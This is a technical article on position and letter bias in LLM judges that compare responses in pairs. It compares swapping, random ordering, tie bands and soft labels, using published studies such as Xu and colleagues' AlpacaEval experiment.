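A tie band does not catch every conflict between the two orders. In the running example, the orders conflict but average 0.6, so the pair remains a win. A pair with soft preferences of 0.9 and 0.12 averages 0.51 and becomes a tie. The band thus catches only conflicts whose two preferences average close to 0.5. It is even less useful with a single call, because a judge with a strong position bias returns a value near 0 or 1, far outside the band.

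Even a narrow band can greatly change a result. Xu and colleagues counted how often a judge's preferences among three models were non-transitive, meaning they did not fit a single ranking. They included cases with ties, such as A beating B and B beating C while A and C tie. The table gives the range over four sets of three models.

| Judge | Non-transitive, simple cut | Non-transitive, with tie band |
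|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.25–2.86% | 3.98–8.45% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.25–1.99% | 20.87–22.86% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo looks about as consistent as GPT-4-Turbo with a simple cut, but far less consistent with the band. It tended to favour one slot so strongly that the average over both orders was close to 0.5, and the band turned many of these averages into ties. Xu and colleagues consider GPT-3.5-Turbo's low non-transitivity rates under the simple cut misleading, since a judge that always preferred the longer response would be perfectly transitive without judging quality at all. That is a reasonable defence of the band, but the size of the difference between the judges still depends on the width the evaluator chose. Under either rule, GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitivity rate was highest when the three models being compared were similar in ability.

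Letting the judge declare a tie is a different procedure, and it tends to work less well. In one comparison by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo explained its reasoning before judging two similar models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. It favoured the same response in both orders on 572 instructions when it had to pick a winner, but on only 474 when it could declare a tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that offering only two verdicts worked best overall. With a five-point scale, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 70.0%.

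### Soft and hard labels in a ranking

To rank many models, evaluators often combine the results of all pairs with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Equal strengths give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 0.41 gives 0.6. The software finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. For each pair of models, it multiplies the number of times i beat j by the logarithm of P(i beats j), and the number of times j beat i by the logarithm of P(j beats i). It then chooses the strengths that maximise the sum of these terms over all pairs.

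The method also accepts fractions of a win. In the running example, a soft label adds 0.6 of a win to A and 0.4 to B, while a hard label adds one win to A. With only these two models and 100 such questions, soft labels would give a difference in strength of 0.41. Hard labels would give A all 100 wins, and the estimated difference would grow without limit. Real results are more mixed, but hard labels can still exaggerate a small, steady advantage.

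Xu and colleagues compared the two in a tournament that paired each of 20 models with every other on AlpacaEval's instructions. GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results before creating labels. They compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. The Spearman and Kendall correlations measure how similar two rankings are, and 100% means an identical order. The last column is calculated from the Kendall figures, using the 190 pairs that 20 models form.

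| Label | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs of models in a different order from Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft preference | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| Tie band, 0.475 to 0.525 | 84.8% | 67.4% | 31 |
| Hard cut at 0.5 | 84.4% | 66.3% | 32 |

The authors conclude that soft labels give more accurate rankings. The order of the results fits that conclusion, but the difference between soft and hard labels is only two pairs out of 190, too small to settle the question. Correcting for response length had a much larger effect, raising the Spearman correlation for soft labels from 85.4% to 96.4%.

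The labels probably matter so little here because each result averages over 805 instructions and all three versions start from an average over both orders. The comparison therefore does not show how well hard labels would perform if each came from a single call in a random order.

### When the judge reasons first or the provider hides log-probabilities

When the judge answers immediately, verdicts sampled at temperature 1 estimate the same probability that the softmax calculation gives directly. With log-probabilities, the evaluator still needs one call in each order but doesn't need to repeat either call.

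This advantage shrinks when the judge writes an explanation before its verdict. The log-probabilities then show how likely each verdict is after that particular explanation, and another call could produce a different one. The overall chance that A wins is an average over all possible explanations:

P(A wins) = sum over explanations of P(explanation) × P(A wins, given that explanation)

Suppose 90% of a judge's explanations lead almost certainly to A and 10% lead almost certainly to B. Each call then returns a soft preference near 1 or near 0, so the evaluator learns little more from it than from the verdict. The evaluator can estimate the 90% only by calling the judge repeatedly and sampling a new explanation each time.

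Wang, Zhang and Choi observed this narrowing when they measured the spread of each judge's verdict probabilities on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 0.5. For GPT-4o picking winners on MT-Bench, the average spread was 0.114 without an explanation and 0.012 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.331 to 0.186.

Whether the explanation is worth this loss depends on the judge. With two possible verdicts and the mean, GPT-4o scored 90.5% without an explanation and 88.6% with one on RewardBench, but 85.9% without and 87.3% with one on MT-Bench. Llama did better with an explanation on both, by 5.6 points on RewardBench and 3.5 on MT-Bench.

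The studies also seem to disagree about how explanations affect position bias. Xu and colleagues found that explanations made GPT-4-Turbo more consistent. When it compared responses from two similar models, it favoured the same response in both orders on 572 of 805 instructions with explanations, up from 473 without. But Wang, Zhang and Choi found that explanations made severe position bias more common. Both can be true if explanations cause fewer conflicts but make the remaining ones more extreme, for instance by giving a response probabilities of 0.99 and 0.02 in the two orders instead of 0.60 and 0.45. The average of two such extreme values is little evidence of which response the judge prefers. This fits the results for GPT-4o on RewardBench, where the gain in accuracy from combining probabilities first was 1.0 point without explanations and only 0.3 with them.

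Access to log-probabilities depends on the model and the software that runs it. Evaluators who run an open-weight model themselves can obtain them directly. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* describes a server that returns them on request. With a commercial model, access depends on the provider. OpenAI supplied them for GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o in the experiments above, but they may not be available for newer models, so evaluators should send a test request before designing a procedure around them.

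If the provider hides log-probabilities, the evaluator has to sample verdicts, which takes far more calls when the result for each pair matters. In the running example, two calls with log-probabilities give the average of 0.6 exactly. Estimating it from sampled verdicts with a standard error of 0.05 takes 30 calls in each order, or 60 in total. Estimating a win rate over hundreds of questions takes far fewer calls per pair, because sampling errors on different questions largely cancel out.

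## What does random order guarantee, and what bias survives it?

If an evaluator tosses a fair coin for the order of each call, one call per pair gives the same result on average as judging every pair in both orders. Let p₁ be the result for response A when it comes first and p₂ the result when it comes second. Each order comes up half the time, so the expected result is

½ × p₁ + ½ × p₂ = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

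Swapping estimates the same average, which is 0.6 in the running example.

This holds for every kind of result except a label made by thresholding the average of both orders, which a single call cannot produce. For soft preferences, p₁ and p₂ are the preferences themselves. For sampled verdicts, they are the probabilities of a win. For labels thresholded at 0.5, they are 1 or 0.

The coin must be fair and unrelated to the responses. If A comes first with probability q, the expected result is the average over orders plus (q − ½) times the order gap. With q = 0.55, the running example gives 0.63 instead of 0.60, and adding more pairs does not correct the error. Showing each model first equally often overall is not enough either. The balance has to hold within each comparison and each judge, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSCAR*, a method for ranking models from several judges'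 verdicts. If an evaluator shows model A first on all the easy questions and second on an equal number of hard ones, the totals match, but the win rate will be wrong if position matters more on the hard questions.

A bug in the shuffling code would have the same effect, so the code is worth checking. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) describes such a check for an experiment with randomised labels and orders. The researchers rebuilt every query from its random seed and sent 2,936 extra queries to confirm that the assignments were uniform.

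### What the coin toss costs

Random order adds variance. For a single pair with an order gap of g, the result is g/2 above the average in one order and g/2 below it in the other. The added variance is therefore g²/4, or 0.09 in the running example.

When verdicts are sampled, the variance from the coin toss adds to the variance from the judge's own randomness. One random-order verdict in the running example has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Of this, 0.15 is sampling noise within the two orders (the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7), and the remaining 0.09 comes from the coin toss. If the evaluator makes K calls and tosses the coin afresh for each, the variance from the coin falls to g²/(4K). Swapping has none of this variance, because each order appears exactly once.

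For a win rate over n pairs, with K random orders each, the order part of the standard error is

√(average of g² / (4nK))

Suppose a deterministic judge compares two models on 800 pairs and changes its verdict on 40% of them when the order is reversed. The order gap is 1 or −1 on those 320 pairs and 0 on the rest, so the average of g² is 0.4. With one call per pair, the order part is √(0.4 / 3,200) = 0.0112, or about 1.1 percentage points. If swapping would give a win rate of 55%, one random order per pair would give a win rate between about 52.8% and 57.2% in 95% of cases. A flip rate of 40% is well within the range that Zarei and colleagues found.

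The usual standard error formula already includes this error, so evaluators don't have to add it separately. If half of the 800 verdicts are wins, the standard error is √(0.25 / 800), or 1.8 points. This is the square root of the sum of the squares of two parts: 1.4 points from the choice of questions and 1.1 from the order. Swapping would remove only the part from the order, and it would require 800 more calls that could instead go to new questions.

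Rerunning the evaluation reduces the order error only if each run draws new random orders, and AlpacaEval reuses the same ones. However, all models on its leaderboard share these orders, so part of the error cancels when an evaluator compares two models' win rates, if the judge's order gaps are similar for both.

### Giving each order exactly half the pairs

Instead of tossing a coin for each pair, the evaluator can shuffle the 800 pairs and show A first on exactly 400 of them. Each pair still has an even chance of either order, so the expected win rate is unchanged. The variance falls because the average of g² has two components:

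average of g² = (average gap)² + variance of the gap between pairs

With exactly half the pairs in each order, the average gap raises A's total on 400 pairs and lowers it by the same amount on the other 400, so it cancels completely. Variation in the gap between pairs remains, because the pairs with the largest gaps may fall mostly in one order. The table shows the part of the standard error due to order for three judges that differ only in how their gaps are distributed.

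| Order gaps across 800 pairs | A coin toss for each pair | Exactly 400 pairs in each order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on 320 pairs, 0 on the rest | 1.12 points | 0.87 points |
| 1 on 160 pairs, −1 on 160, 0 on the rest | 1.12 points | 1.12 points |
| 0.4 on every pair | 0.71 points | 0 points |

Real judges vary just as widely. In Zarei and colleagues' test with the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 leaned so strongly towards the first slot that exact balance would remove about half of its order variance, if its verdicts were deterministic. GPT-5-mini leaned only slightly, so exact balance would remove less than 1%. Exact balance requires nothing extra, so there is little reason not to use it, but it helps noticeably only when the judge leans strongly towards one slot.

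Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, reach a similar conclusion for a different format, in which the judge accepts or rejects a whole batch of items in one prompt. They prove that random and balanced orders give each item the same expected score, so any advantage of balance must come from lower variance. They then simulated batches of six items. For a judge modelled on Claude Haiku 4.5, which treated the first item very differently from the rest, balancing the order raised the rate of identifying the best item by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points over random ordering. They found no gain for a judge modelled on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose treatment of items varied less with position. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* also found almost no difference between balanced and random orders of the score options in a rubric.

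### Random order in a large evaluation

Random order worked well in a study of training data by Sana, Wu and Wells (2026). *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* trained models on preferences from a panel chosen by sortition, the kind of lottery used to select a citizens' assembly. To compare the results, GPT-5.2 ranked five models' answers to 3,000 questions. It ranked each set five times at temperature 0, with the answers in a new random order for each call.

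The researchers measured the position effect and gave it as their reason for randomising. Across 15,000 rankings, each slot's response came top between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time. With an unbiased judge, every slot's share would be about 20%. Chance alone would typically shift these shares by about 0.3 points, so the effect is real, though small.

Their data also put an upper limit on the order error. Each of the 15,000 rankings compares any two models once, and the variance of a single win or loss is at most 0.25. Even if the order had decided every comparison, it would have added a standard error of at most √(0.25 / 15,000), or 0.4 percentage points. The closest head-to-head result they discuss is 52.0% to 48.0%, which is 2.0 points from an even split, so judging every question in mirrored orders would hardly have changed the conclusion.

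Five responses have 120 possible orders, so reversing one order doesn't cover them all as it does with two responses. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) measured how much order variance remains when a judge compares four responses and the evaluator uses only four of the 24 possible orders. Four different random orders leave 21.7% of the variance. With Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, four rotations left 10.3%. Rotation puts every response in every slot once, but the responses always follow one another in the same circular sequence. A Williams square design, which also balances which responses are adjacent and which come earlier, left 4.9% with the same judge.

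All of these procedures bring the result closer to the judge's own average over orders, which may be wrong. When Yuan and Yuan switched from rotations to Williams squares on order-sensitive items, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B's choices changed between starting orders fell from 23.5% to 19.7%, but its accuracy rose by only 0.06 percentage points.

### When the errors do not average out

Random order relies on errors in opposite directions cancelling over many pairs, and with few pairs they may not cancel. If an evaluator comparing two models tosses a coin to set the order for each of 20 pairs, one of the models will come first in at least 14 of them about 12% of the time. A judge that always picks the first response would then give that model a win rate of 70% or more, even if the two were equally good. Putting each model first in exactly 10 pairs would prevent this particular error.

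More pairs do not help if each label matters individually. In the example with 800 pairs, the coin flip alone determines the label on 320 of them. The win rate can still be accurate, but the evaluator would need to run the pairs in both orders to identify those labels.

This matters when the labels are used to train a model. Random order prevents one serious problem, a consistent advantage for the model whose responses would otherwise always come first. But the 320 labels are then pure noise, and training uses them like any other preference. According to *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of LLM judges, researchers who generate preference data for training have widely adopted swapping, and they label conflicting verdicts as ties.

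The same problem arises when a judge selects a response to use. *Searching for Sound-Meaning Collisions* (2026), which describes a system for translating puns, found that candidate order still influenced which translation the judges selected after randomisation. This is to be expected, because randomisation only changes which candidate gets the favoured slot.

A third group of errors affects statistics that are not simple averages of the results. Suppose the evaluator counts how often A wins clearly, meaning with a soft preference of at least 0.8. In the running example, the average over both orders is 0.6, so the pair is not a clear win. The table shows how often it would count as one with random orders.

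| Procedure | Chance that the pair counts as a clear win |
|---|---|
| One random order | 50% |
| Average of two random orders | 25% |
| Average of four random orders | 6% |
| Average of both orders (swapping) | 0% |

With one random order, half of all such pairs would count as clear wins. Collecting more pairs makes this wrong figure more precise without correcting it, but judging each pair in more orders reduces the error.

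Majority votes have a similar problem, which is why A won 75% of the majority votes over 11 random-order calls in the earlier example, not 60%.

Random order can produce non-transitive preferences even when the judge has no preference among the models. For example, a judge might compare three models and always pick the first response. If each pair is judged in both orders, all three pairs are ties, so there is no cycle. With one random order per pair, either model is equally likely to win. Two of the eight possible combinations of verdicts are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so the evaluator would find cycles on about 25% of questions.

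Two common statistics are safer than they may look:

- Accuracy against known labels is a plain average. One random order therefore gives an unbiased estimate of how often a single call is right, averaged over both orders. It doesn't estimate the accuracy of a verdict that combines two calls, which can be higher.
- Bradley-Terry strengths are not plain averages, but the software calculates them from the models' win totals. With enough questions, the noise in those totals becomes negligible, and random order leads to the same strengths as averaging both orders.

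### Swapping also flattens preferences

Some effects of position remain even when the evaluator judges every pair in both orders. This is why the running example's plain average is 0.60, while averaging log-odds gives 0.66. If the judge's true preference for A is 0.66 and position shifts its log-odds by the same amount in either direction, putting A first raises its probability by 0.24, to 0.90, and putting A second lowers it by 0.36, to 0.30. The drop is larger because 0.66 is closer to 1 than to 0, so the average ends up closer to one half.

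*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a method that combines LLM and human preferences, calls the 0.66 the position-debiased preference. When the evaluator averages probabilities or counts wins, swapping and random order both estimate 0.60 instead.

Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the size of this flattening when two responses are close in quality. Let D be the first slot's share of wins minus the second slot's when the responses are equally good. Averaging over orders then multiplies the judge's log-odds by about 1 − D². In the running example, under the model, the judge would pick the first of two equal responses 82% of the time, so D is 0.64 and the factor is 0.59. The exact log-odds are 0.41 for the plain average and 0.67 for the debiased preference, a ratio of 0.60. For a judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time, the factor is 0.36.

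Liu and colleagues tested the formula by estimating position effects on one set of questions, then measuring on another set how strongly each judge responded to differences in quality, with and without a correction for position. Of the 18 judges, 15 had usable estimates, and the correlation between the logarithms of their observed and predicted factors was 0.99. Averaging matched orders instead of correcting for position left Llama-4-Scout with 54% of its estimated sensitivity to quality and gemma-3n-E4B with 71%. The median judge kept 93%, so the loss is large only for judges with a strong position bias.

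Flattening does not change the winner of a pair if the position effect is symmetrical, but it does make differences between models look smaller. It can also mislead an evaluator who discards judges that seem insensitive to quality. On the UltraFeedback dataset, Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges by sensitivity when the analysis ignored position and 15th when the analysis accounted for it.

Li and Ding show that averaging probabilities can make two groups of equal average quality appear different. They simulated two groups of 15 items with the same mean on the log-odds scale, one with widely spread quality and the other with almost no spread. Plain averages favoured the spread-out group in 83.1% of simulations with 30 batches and in 98.1% with 150. A significance test that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them 18.1% of the time with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. False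 positives became more frequent with more data because the random noise shrank while the false difference remained.

The two groups really do differ in average acceptance rate, and an evaluator who wants to know what share of responses a judge will accept should report that rate. It is misleading only as a measure of average quality on the log-odds scale. The same is true of the 0.60 in the running example.

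### Can averaging log-odds solve the problem?

*AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) argues for averaging logarithms instead of probabilities. If each position adds a fixed amount to a response's log-odds, and each response occupies every position once, all responses receive the same total and the position effect cancels exactly, which averaging probabilities does not guarantee.

The assumption that position shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount is only an approximation. In the report's tests with more than two options, reversing the options still changed the answer on 13.8% of items in one dataset and 18.3% in another, even after averaging the logarithms over all rotations. With two responses, a reversal cannot change the average, because the two rotations are the only two orders. But if position shifts the log-odds more in one order than in the other, the average will still contain part of the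 effect.

Averaging log-odds is also impractical with single verdicts, since a win has infinite log-odds. The evaluator needs log-probabilities, many samples or a statistical model of the judge. A model can separate preference from position even if each pair appears in only one order, as Cai and colleagues prove. Suppose the judge sees A before B, B before C and C before A. If s is the strength of each response and b the advantage of the first slot, the log-odds that the first response wins are

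- s(A) − s(B) + b
- s(B) − s(C) + b
- s(C) − s(A) + b

Adding the three lines cancels the strengths and leaves 3b. Random order across many pairs produces plenty of such loops, so an evaluator who recorded the order of every call can estimate b afterwards and correct for it. This assumes that b is the same for every pair, which is false for a judge that favours the first slot on some pairs and the second on others.

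### Letters can carry a bias of their own

Most pairwise prompts label the responses "A" and "B", and a judge may prefer one letter wherever it appears. Whether random order or swapping cancels this preference depends on how the evaluator assigns the letters.

In the usual prompt, the first response is always A and the second always B, so if a judge always answers "B", each response wins once over the two orders and the average is 0.5. But if the letters move with the responses, the model whose response is labeled "B" wins in both orders. The judge's flip rate is then zero, and that model gets a firm win under the strict swapping rule and a 100% win rate under random order, even though the judge never compared the responses.

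An early experiment with Llama 2 shows that a model can prefer an option because of its letter. *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, a blog post, describes how the 7B chat version classified short extracts from film reviews as "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It was right on 100% of the positive extracts but only 15% of the negative ones. This could have been a preference for positive answers or for the option it had read last, so the researchers changed one thing at a time. The model leaned towards negative when B meant negative, and towards the first option when B was listed first, which shows that it was favouring the letter B.

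Replacing the letters with P for positive and N for negative largely solved the problem, raising average accuracy over the two classes from 57.5% to 85.5% (75% on positive extracts and 96% on negative ones). The post recommends varying letters and order in all combinations, which takes four prompts for two responses. Drawing both at random and independently gives the same expected result with one prompt. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* randomised the letters for three roles in this way. Giving all six assignments exactly equal weight changed its main results by at most 0.1 percentage points.

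Many tests cannot distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer to each of four lettered positions and found that some models avoided option D, but D was always the last option. The results of *LLMAdBench* are ambiguous in the same way. Most of its judges favoured the response presented as "Version B", Llama-4-Maverick favoured "Version A", and only GPT-5.4 had no clear preference in either condition.

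Changing the labels while keeping the order can separate the two explanations, and in newer models it has tended to point to position:

- In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a study of image selection, a Qwen model picked the first image in 51.8% of calls even when two-character codes replaced the letters. An even spread would have been 27.8%.
- *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, found that Llama 3.3 tended to favour the second option whether the options had letters or numbers.

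If the evaluator keeps the letters fixed to the slots, the letter and the slot act as a single position effect that each response receives equally often, so the evaluator does not need to know which explanation is right.

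## What did the direct comparison on AlpacaEval find?

Xu and colleagues compared swapping with random order by counting how often each produced preferences that do not fit a single ranking. Swapping produced 17% to 44% fewer such cases with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, but slightly more with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They conclude that swapping works better for strong judges, and they suggest that random order may leave some position bias when preferences come from log-probabilities. Their data also fit the simpler explanation that both procedures give the same result on average but a single random-order call is noisier.

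### How the comparison worked

The researchers used 805 instructions from AlpacaEval and the responses of 20 models. Both judges, now several generations old, used AlpacaEval's prompt at temperature 0 and gave soft preferences. Each judge saw every pair of responses four times, twice in each order. For swapping, the researchers averaged the four results, and for random order, they picked one of the four at random. Because both procedures used the same calls, any difference between them must come from how the researchers selected and combined the results.

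The random-order version closely resembles AlpacaEval's own procedure. It takes 152,950 calls to compare all 20 models with each other, while swapping with two calls per order takes 611,800.

The study looked first at individual instructions, using both judges and four sets of three models. It then used GPT-4-Turbo alone to calculate win rates between all 20 models.

### Two measures of non-transitivity

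One measure is the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences among three models are non-transitive. Each of the three pairs can be a win, tie or loss, which gives 27 possible patterns, 13 of which fit a ranking. Of the 14 that don't, only two are full cycles. The other 12 involve ties, so the share depends heavily on the range treated as a tie, which is 0.475 to 0.525.

Anyone reusing this measure should not copy the preprint's list of patterns, because it includes two that do fit a ranking, such as B over A, A over C and B over C. These are probably misprints, since including such ordinary results would have made the reported counts much higher.

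The share treats a narrow contradiction and a blatant one alike, so Xu and colleagues added a second measure, the soft non-transitivity deviation. It uses two of the three preferences to predict the third. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, then

log-odds of A over B = log-odds of A over C − log-odds of B over C

The researchers convert the predicted log-odds back into a probability and use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much it differs from the observed one. The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities match and, with natural logarithms, at most 0.69. They average it over the three pairs.

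For example, GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of the time. The divergence between the predicted and observed win rates is about 0.001.

### Results for three models at a time

The table gives the number of non-transitive cases among the 805 instructions. The first model in each set has the highest win rate on AlpacaEval and the last has the lowest. The final set contains three models of similar strength.

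| Judge | Models | Random order, tie band | Swapping, tie band | Random order, no band | Swapping, no band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 44 | 32 | 40 | 2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 65 | 48 | 58 | 10 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 57 | 32 | 55 | 8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 82 | 68 | 74 | 23 |
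| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 166 | 172 | 164 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 157 | 181 | 151 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 157 | 184 | 156 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 158 | 168 | 154 | 16 |

With the tie band, swapping reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cases in all four sets. The reduction ranged from 17% for the three similar models to 44% for the set with Yi-34B. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping increased the count by 4% to 17%. Some of these increases could be due to chance, because the random-order counts appear to come from a single draw, and a new draw would typically change GPT-3.5-Turbo's counts by about 11 cases.

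Without the band, swapping helps both judges much more. It removes 69% to 95% of the cases for GPT-4-Turbo and 90% to 95% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the apparent exception for weak judges disappears. (The paper's own table gives GPT-3.5-Turbo a rate of 0.25% on the second set, but its chart shows 8 cases, or 0.99%.)

### Why GPT-3.5-Turbo seemed to get worse

GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts depended mostly on position. It preferred the same response in both orders on only 17% to 27% of pairs, compared with 59% to 81% for GPT-4-Turbo. In a single call, about 86% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's soft preferences were very close to 0 or 1. Averaging the two orders often cancelled these extremes, so about 60% of its averages fell close to 0.5, compared with only 10% to 14% for GPT-4-Turbo.

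Counting these averages as ties can create non-transitive patterns even when the averages themselves give a consistent ranking. Suppose the averages are 0.52 for A over B, 0.52 for B over C and 0.54 for A over C. These rank A first, B second and C third. With the band, however, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, which the researchers would count as non-transitive.

A single random-order call rarely falls inside the band, because a judge with a strong position bias gives values near 0 or 1. The band therefore adds at most 6 cases to GPT-3.5-Turbo's random-order counts but more than 150 to its swapping counts. Random order also produces a different kind of case. Without the band, all its cases are full cycles, and they occur on 19% to 20% of instructions, not far below the 25% expected from a judge that always picks the first response.

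Xu and colleagues defend the band by pointing to GPT-3.5-Turbo's high soft deviation, about 0.26 compared with 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo. They take this as evidence of substantial non-transitivity that the count without the band misses.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's soft deviation could reflect position bias in single calls rather than contradictions that remain after swapping. As the formula is written, the researchers calculate the divergence for each call before averaging, so position bias raises the score even when they use both orders. A judge that has no preference between responses but always gives the first one 0.99 would also score about 0.26 if the order of each pair varied independently.

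The warning that swapping may backfire for weak judges thus depends on how the evaluator counts ties. Swapping correctly showed that GPT-3.5-Turbo had little preference between most responses. Random order instead recorded each near-tie as a clear win for one side, hiding how weak the preference was.

### How much non-transitivity comes from position

To separate the causes, Xu and colleagues classified an instruction as consistent if the judge preferred the same response in both orders for all three pairs, and as ambiguous otherwise. Across the four sets, only two of GPT-4-Turbo's roughly 1,140 consistent cases were non-transitive. Its other non-transitive cases were all ambiguous.

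The authors take the two exceptions as evidence that position bias is not the only cause and that judges may also have cyclic preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors. The exceptions remain without the tie band, so they are real cycles, but two cases are too few to show that this matters in practice. The low rate of cycles among consistent instructions also does not prove that position bias causes nearly all the other cycles, because instructions on which the order makes no difference tend to be those with clear differences in quality, where cycles are less likely anyway.

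Non-transitivity was more common when the order gaps were larger. For every set of three models, the researchers added up the absolute order gaps of the three pairs, which gives a total between 0 and 3. When the total was below 0.5, only 0.05% of GPT-4-Turbo's cases were non-transitive. The rate was 2.64% for totals between 1 and 1.5, and 40.21% for totals above 2.5. This relationship is partly arithmetic, because a pair with an order gap of 0.9 must have an average between 0.45 and 0.55, so small differences can easily decide the winner or produce a tie.

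Reducing the number of order conflicts doesn't necessarily reduce non-transitivity. On the set of three similar models, asking GPT-4-Turbo to explain its choice raised the number of consistent instructions from 217 to 301, but non-transitive cases also rose, from 68 to 153 with the tie band and from 23 to 47 without it. One likely reason is that explanations make the remaining conflicts more extreme. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria barely changed the number of non-transitive cases with the tie band, which fell from 68 to 64.

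More recent judges also produce non-transitive preferences. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that the literature consistently finds such preferences to be common, and more common in weaker judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, the rate of full cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Gupta and Kumar's *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* found average violation rates of only 0.8% to 4.1% on a set of text summaries, but between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle.

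Rates from different studies are comparable only if the researchers handled order and ties in the same way. On the set with Yi-34B, GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate ranged from 2% to 23%, depending on these choices.

### Results for overall win rates

Most of the contradictions disappeared when the researchers averaged over all 805 instructions. With swapping, the win rates from GPT-4-Turbo's judgments of the 20 models contained no cycles. With one random-order call per pair, they contained one cycle: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

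This cycle involves three models that the judge rated almost equally. The table shows their win rates, rounded to whole percentages.

| Comparison | Swapping | One random order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B against Yi-34B | 50% | 52% |
| Yi-34B against Claude 3 Opus | 50% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus against Qwen1.5-72B | 51% | 51% |

An error of one or two percentage points is enough to create the cycle. If three models are equal and each win rate has independent noise, a cycle appears a quarter of the time. A cycle among 20 models, several of which are nearly tied, is therefore unsurprising.

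Xu and colleagues also calculated the soft deviation from the win rates. It was 4.00 × 10⁻⁴ with swapping and averaged 5.38 × 10⁻⁴ over 50 repeats of the random draw, with a standard deviation of 0.04 × 10⁻⁴. The increase of about a third is much too large to be due to chance in a single draw.

The difference is small in practice. For win rates near 50%, a deviation of 4.00 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a typical mismatch of 2.8 percentage points between the observed and predicted win rates, compared with 3.3 points with random order.

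The test also changed both the ordering method and the number of calls. Swapping used a balanced pair of orders and four calls, while random order used one call. The authors credit both changes, but their result cannot show how much each contributed. At temperature 0, the repeated calls probably mattered less than the second order. The researchers could settle this with the same recorded data by comparing the average of two calls in one randomly chosen order with the average of one call in each order.

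### Do log-probabilities leave bias behind?

Xu and colleagues expected random order to do worse because each preference is "determined by log probability rather than a binary label". They argue that random assignment may therefore not fully remove position bias.

This argument fails for a win rate because random order and swapping have the same expected value, whether the results are soft preferences or sampled verdicts. In the running example, that value is 0.6 for both kinds of result.

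Log-probabilities make random order more precise because they remove the sampling noise. In the running example, the variance of a single result falls from 0.24 to 0.09.

The argument is stronger for measures that are not simple averages. Suppose a judge has no real preference among three responses but always gives 0.9 to whichever response in a pair appears first. If the evaluator averages both orders before calculating the soft deviation, all three preferences are 0.5 and the deviation is 0. With one random order per pair, each preference is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the expected deviation is about 0.18. Each preference is still correct on average, but the formula turns the noise into apparent non-transitivity.

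Noise also explains why random order consistently gave a higher deviation across the 50 repeats. For small differences, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is approximately the squared difference divided by 8p(1 − p), where p is the probability being compared. Because the difference is squared, errors in either direction increase the divergence, and averaging the deviations over repeated draws does not remove this effect.

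### How much of the increase noise can explain

A rough calculation, not from the paper, suggests that noise alone could account for most or all of the increase. It starts from the variance that choosing the order by coin toss adds to a single result, which is a quarter of the squared order gap.

The paper's histograms give an idea of how large the gaps were. Soft preferences from single calls were more spread out than averages over both orders, and the difference in variance should equal a quarter of the mean squared gap. For GPT-4-Turbo, this gives a mean squared gap of about 0.2 for the set with the largest differences in strength and 0.3 for the three similar models. The calculation with the lower figure is as follows:

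1. The added variance of one win rate is 0.2 / (4 × 805), or 6.2 × 10⁻⁵. This is a standard error of 0.8 percentage points.
2. The soft deviation compares one win rate with a prediction from two others. When all three are near 50%, their variances add up, giving 1.9 × 10⁻⁴.
3. With p = 0.5, the divisor 8p(1 − p) is 2. The expected increase in the soft deviation is therefore about 0.9 × 10⁻⁴.

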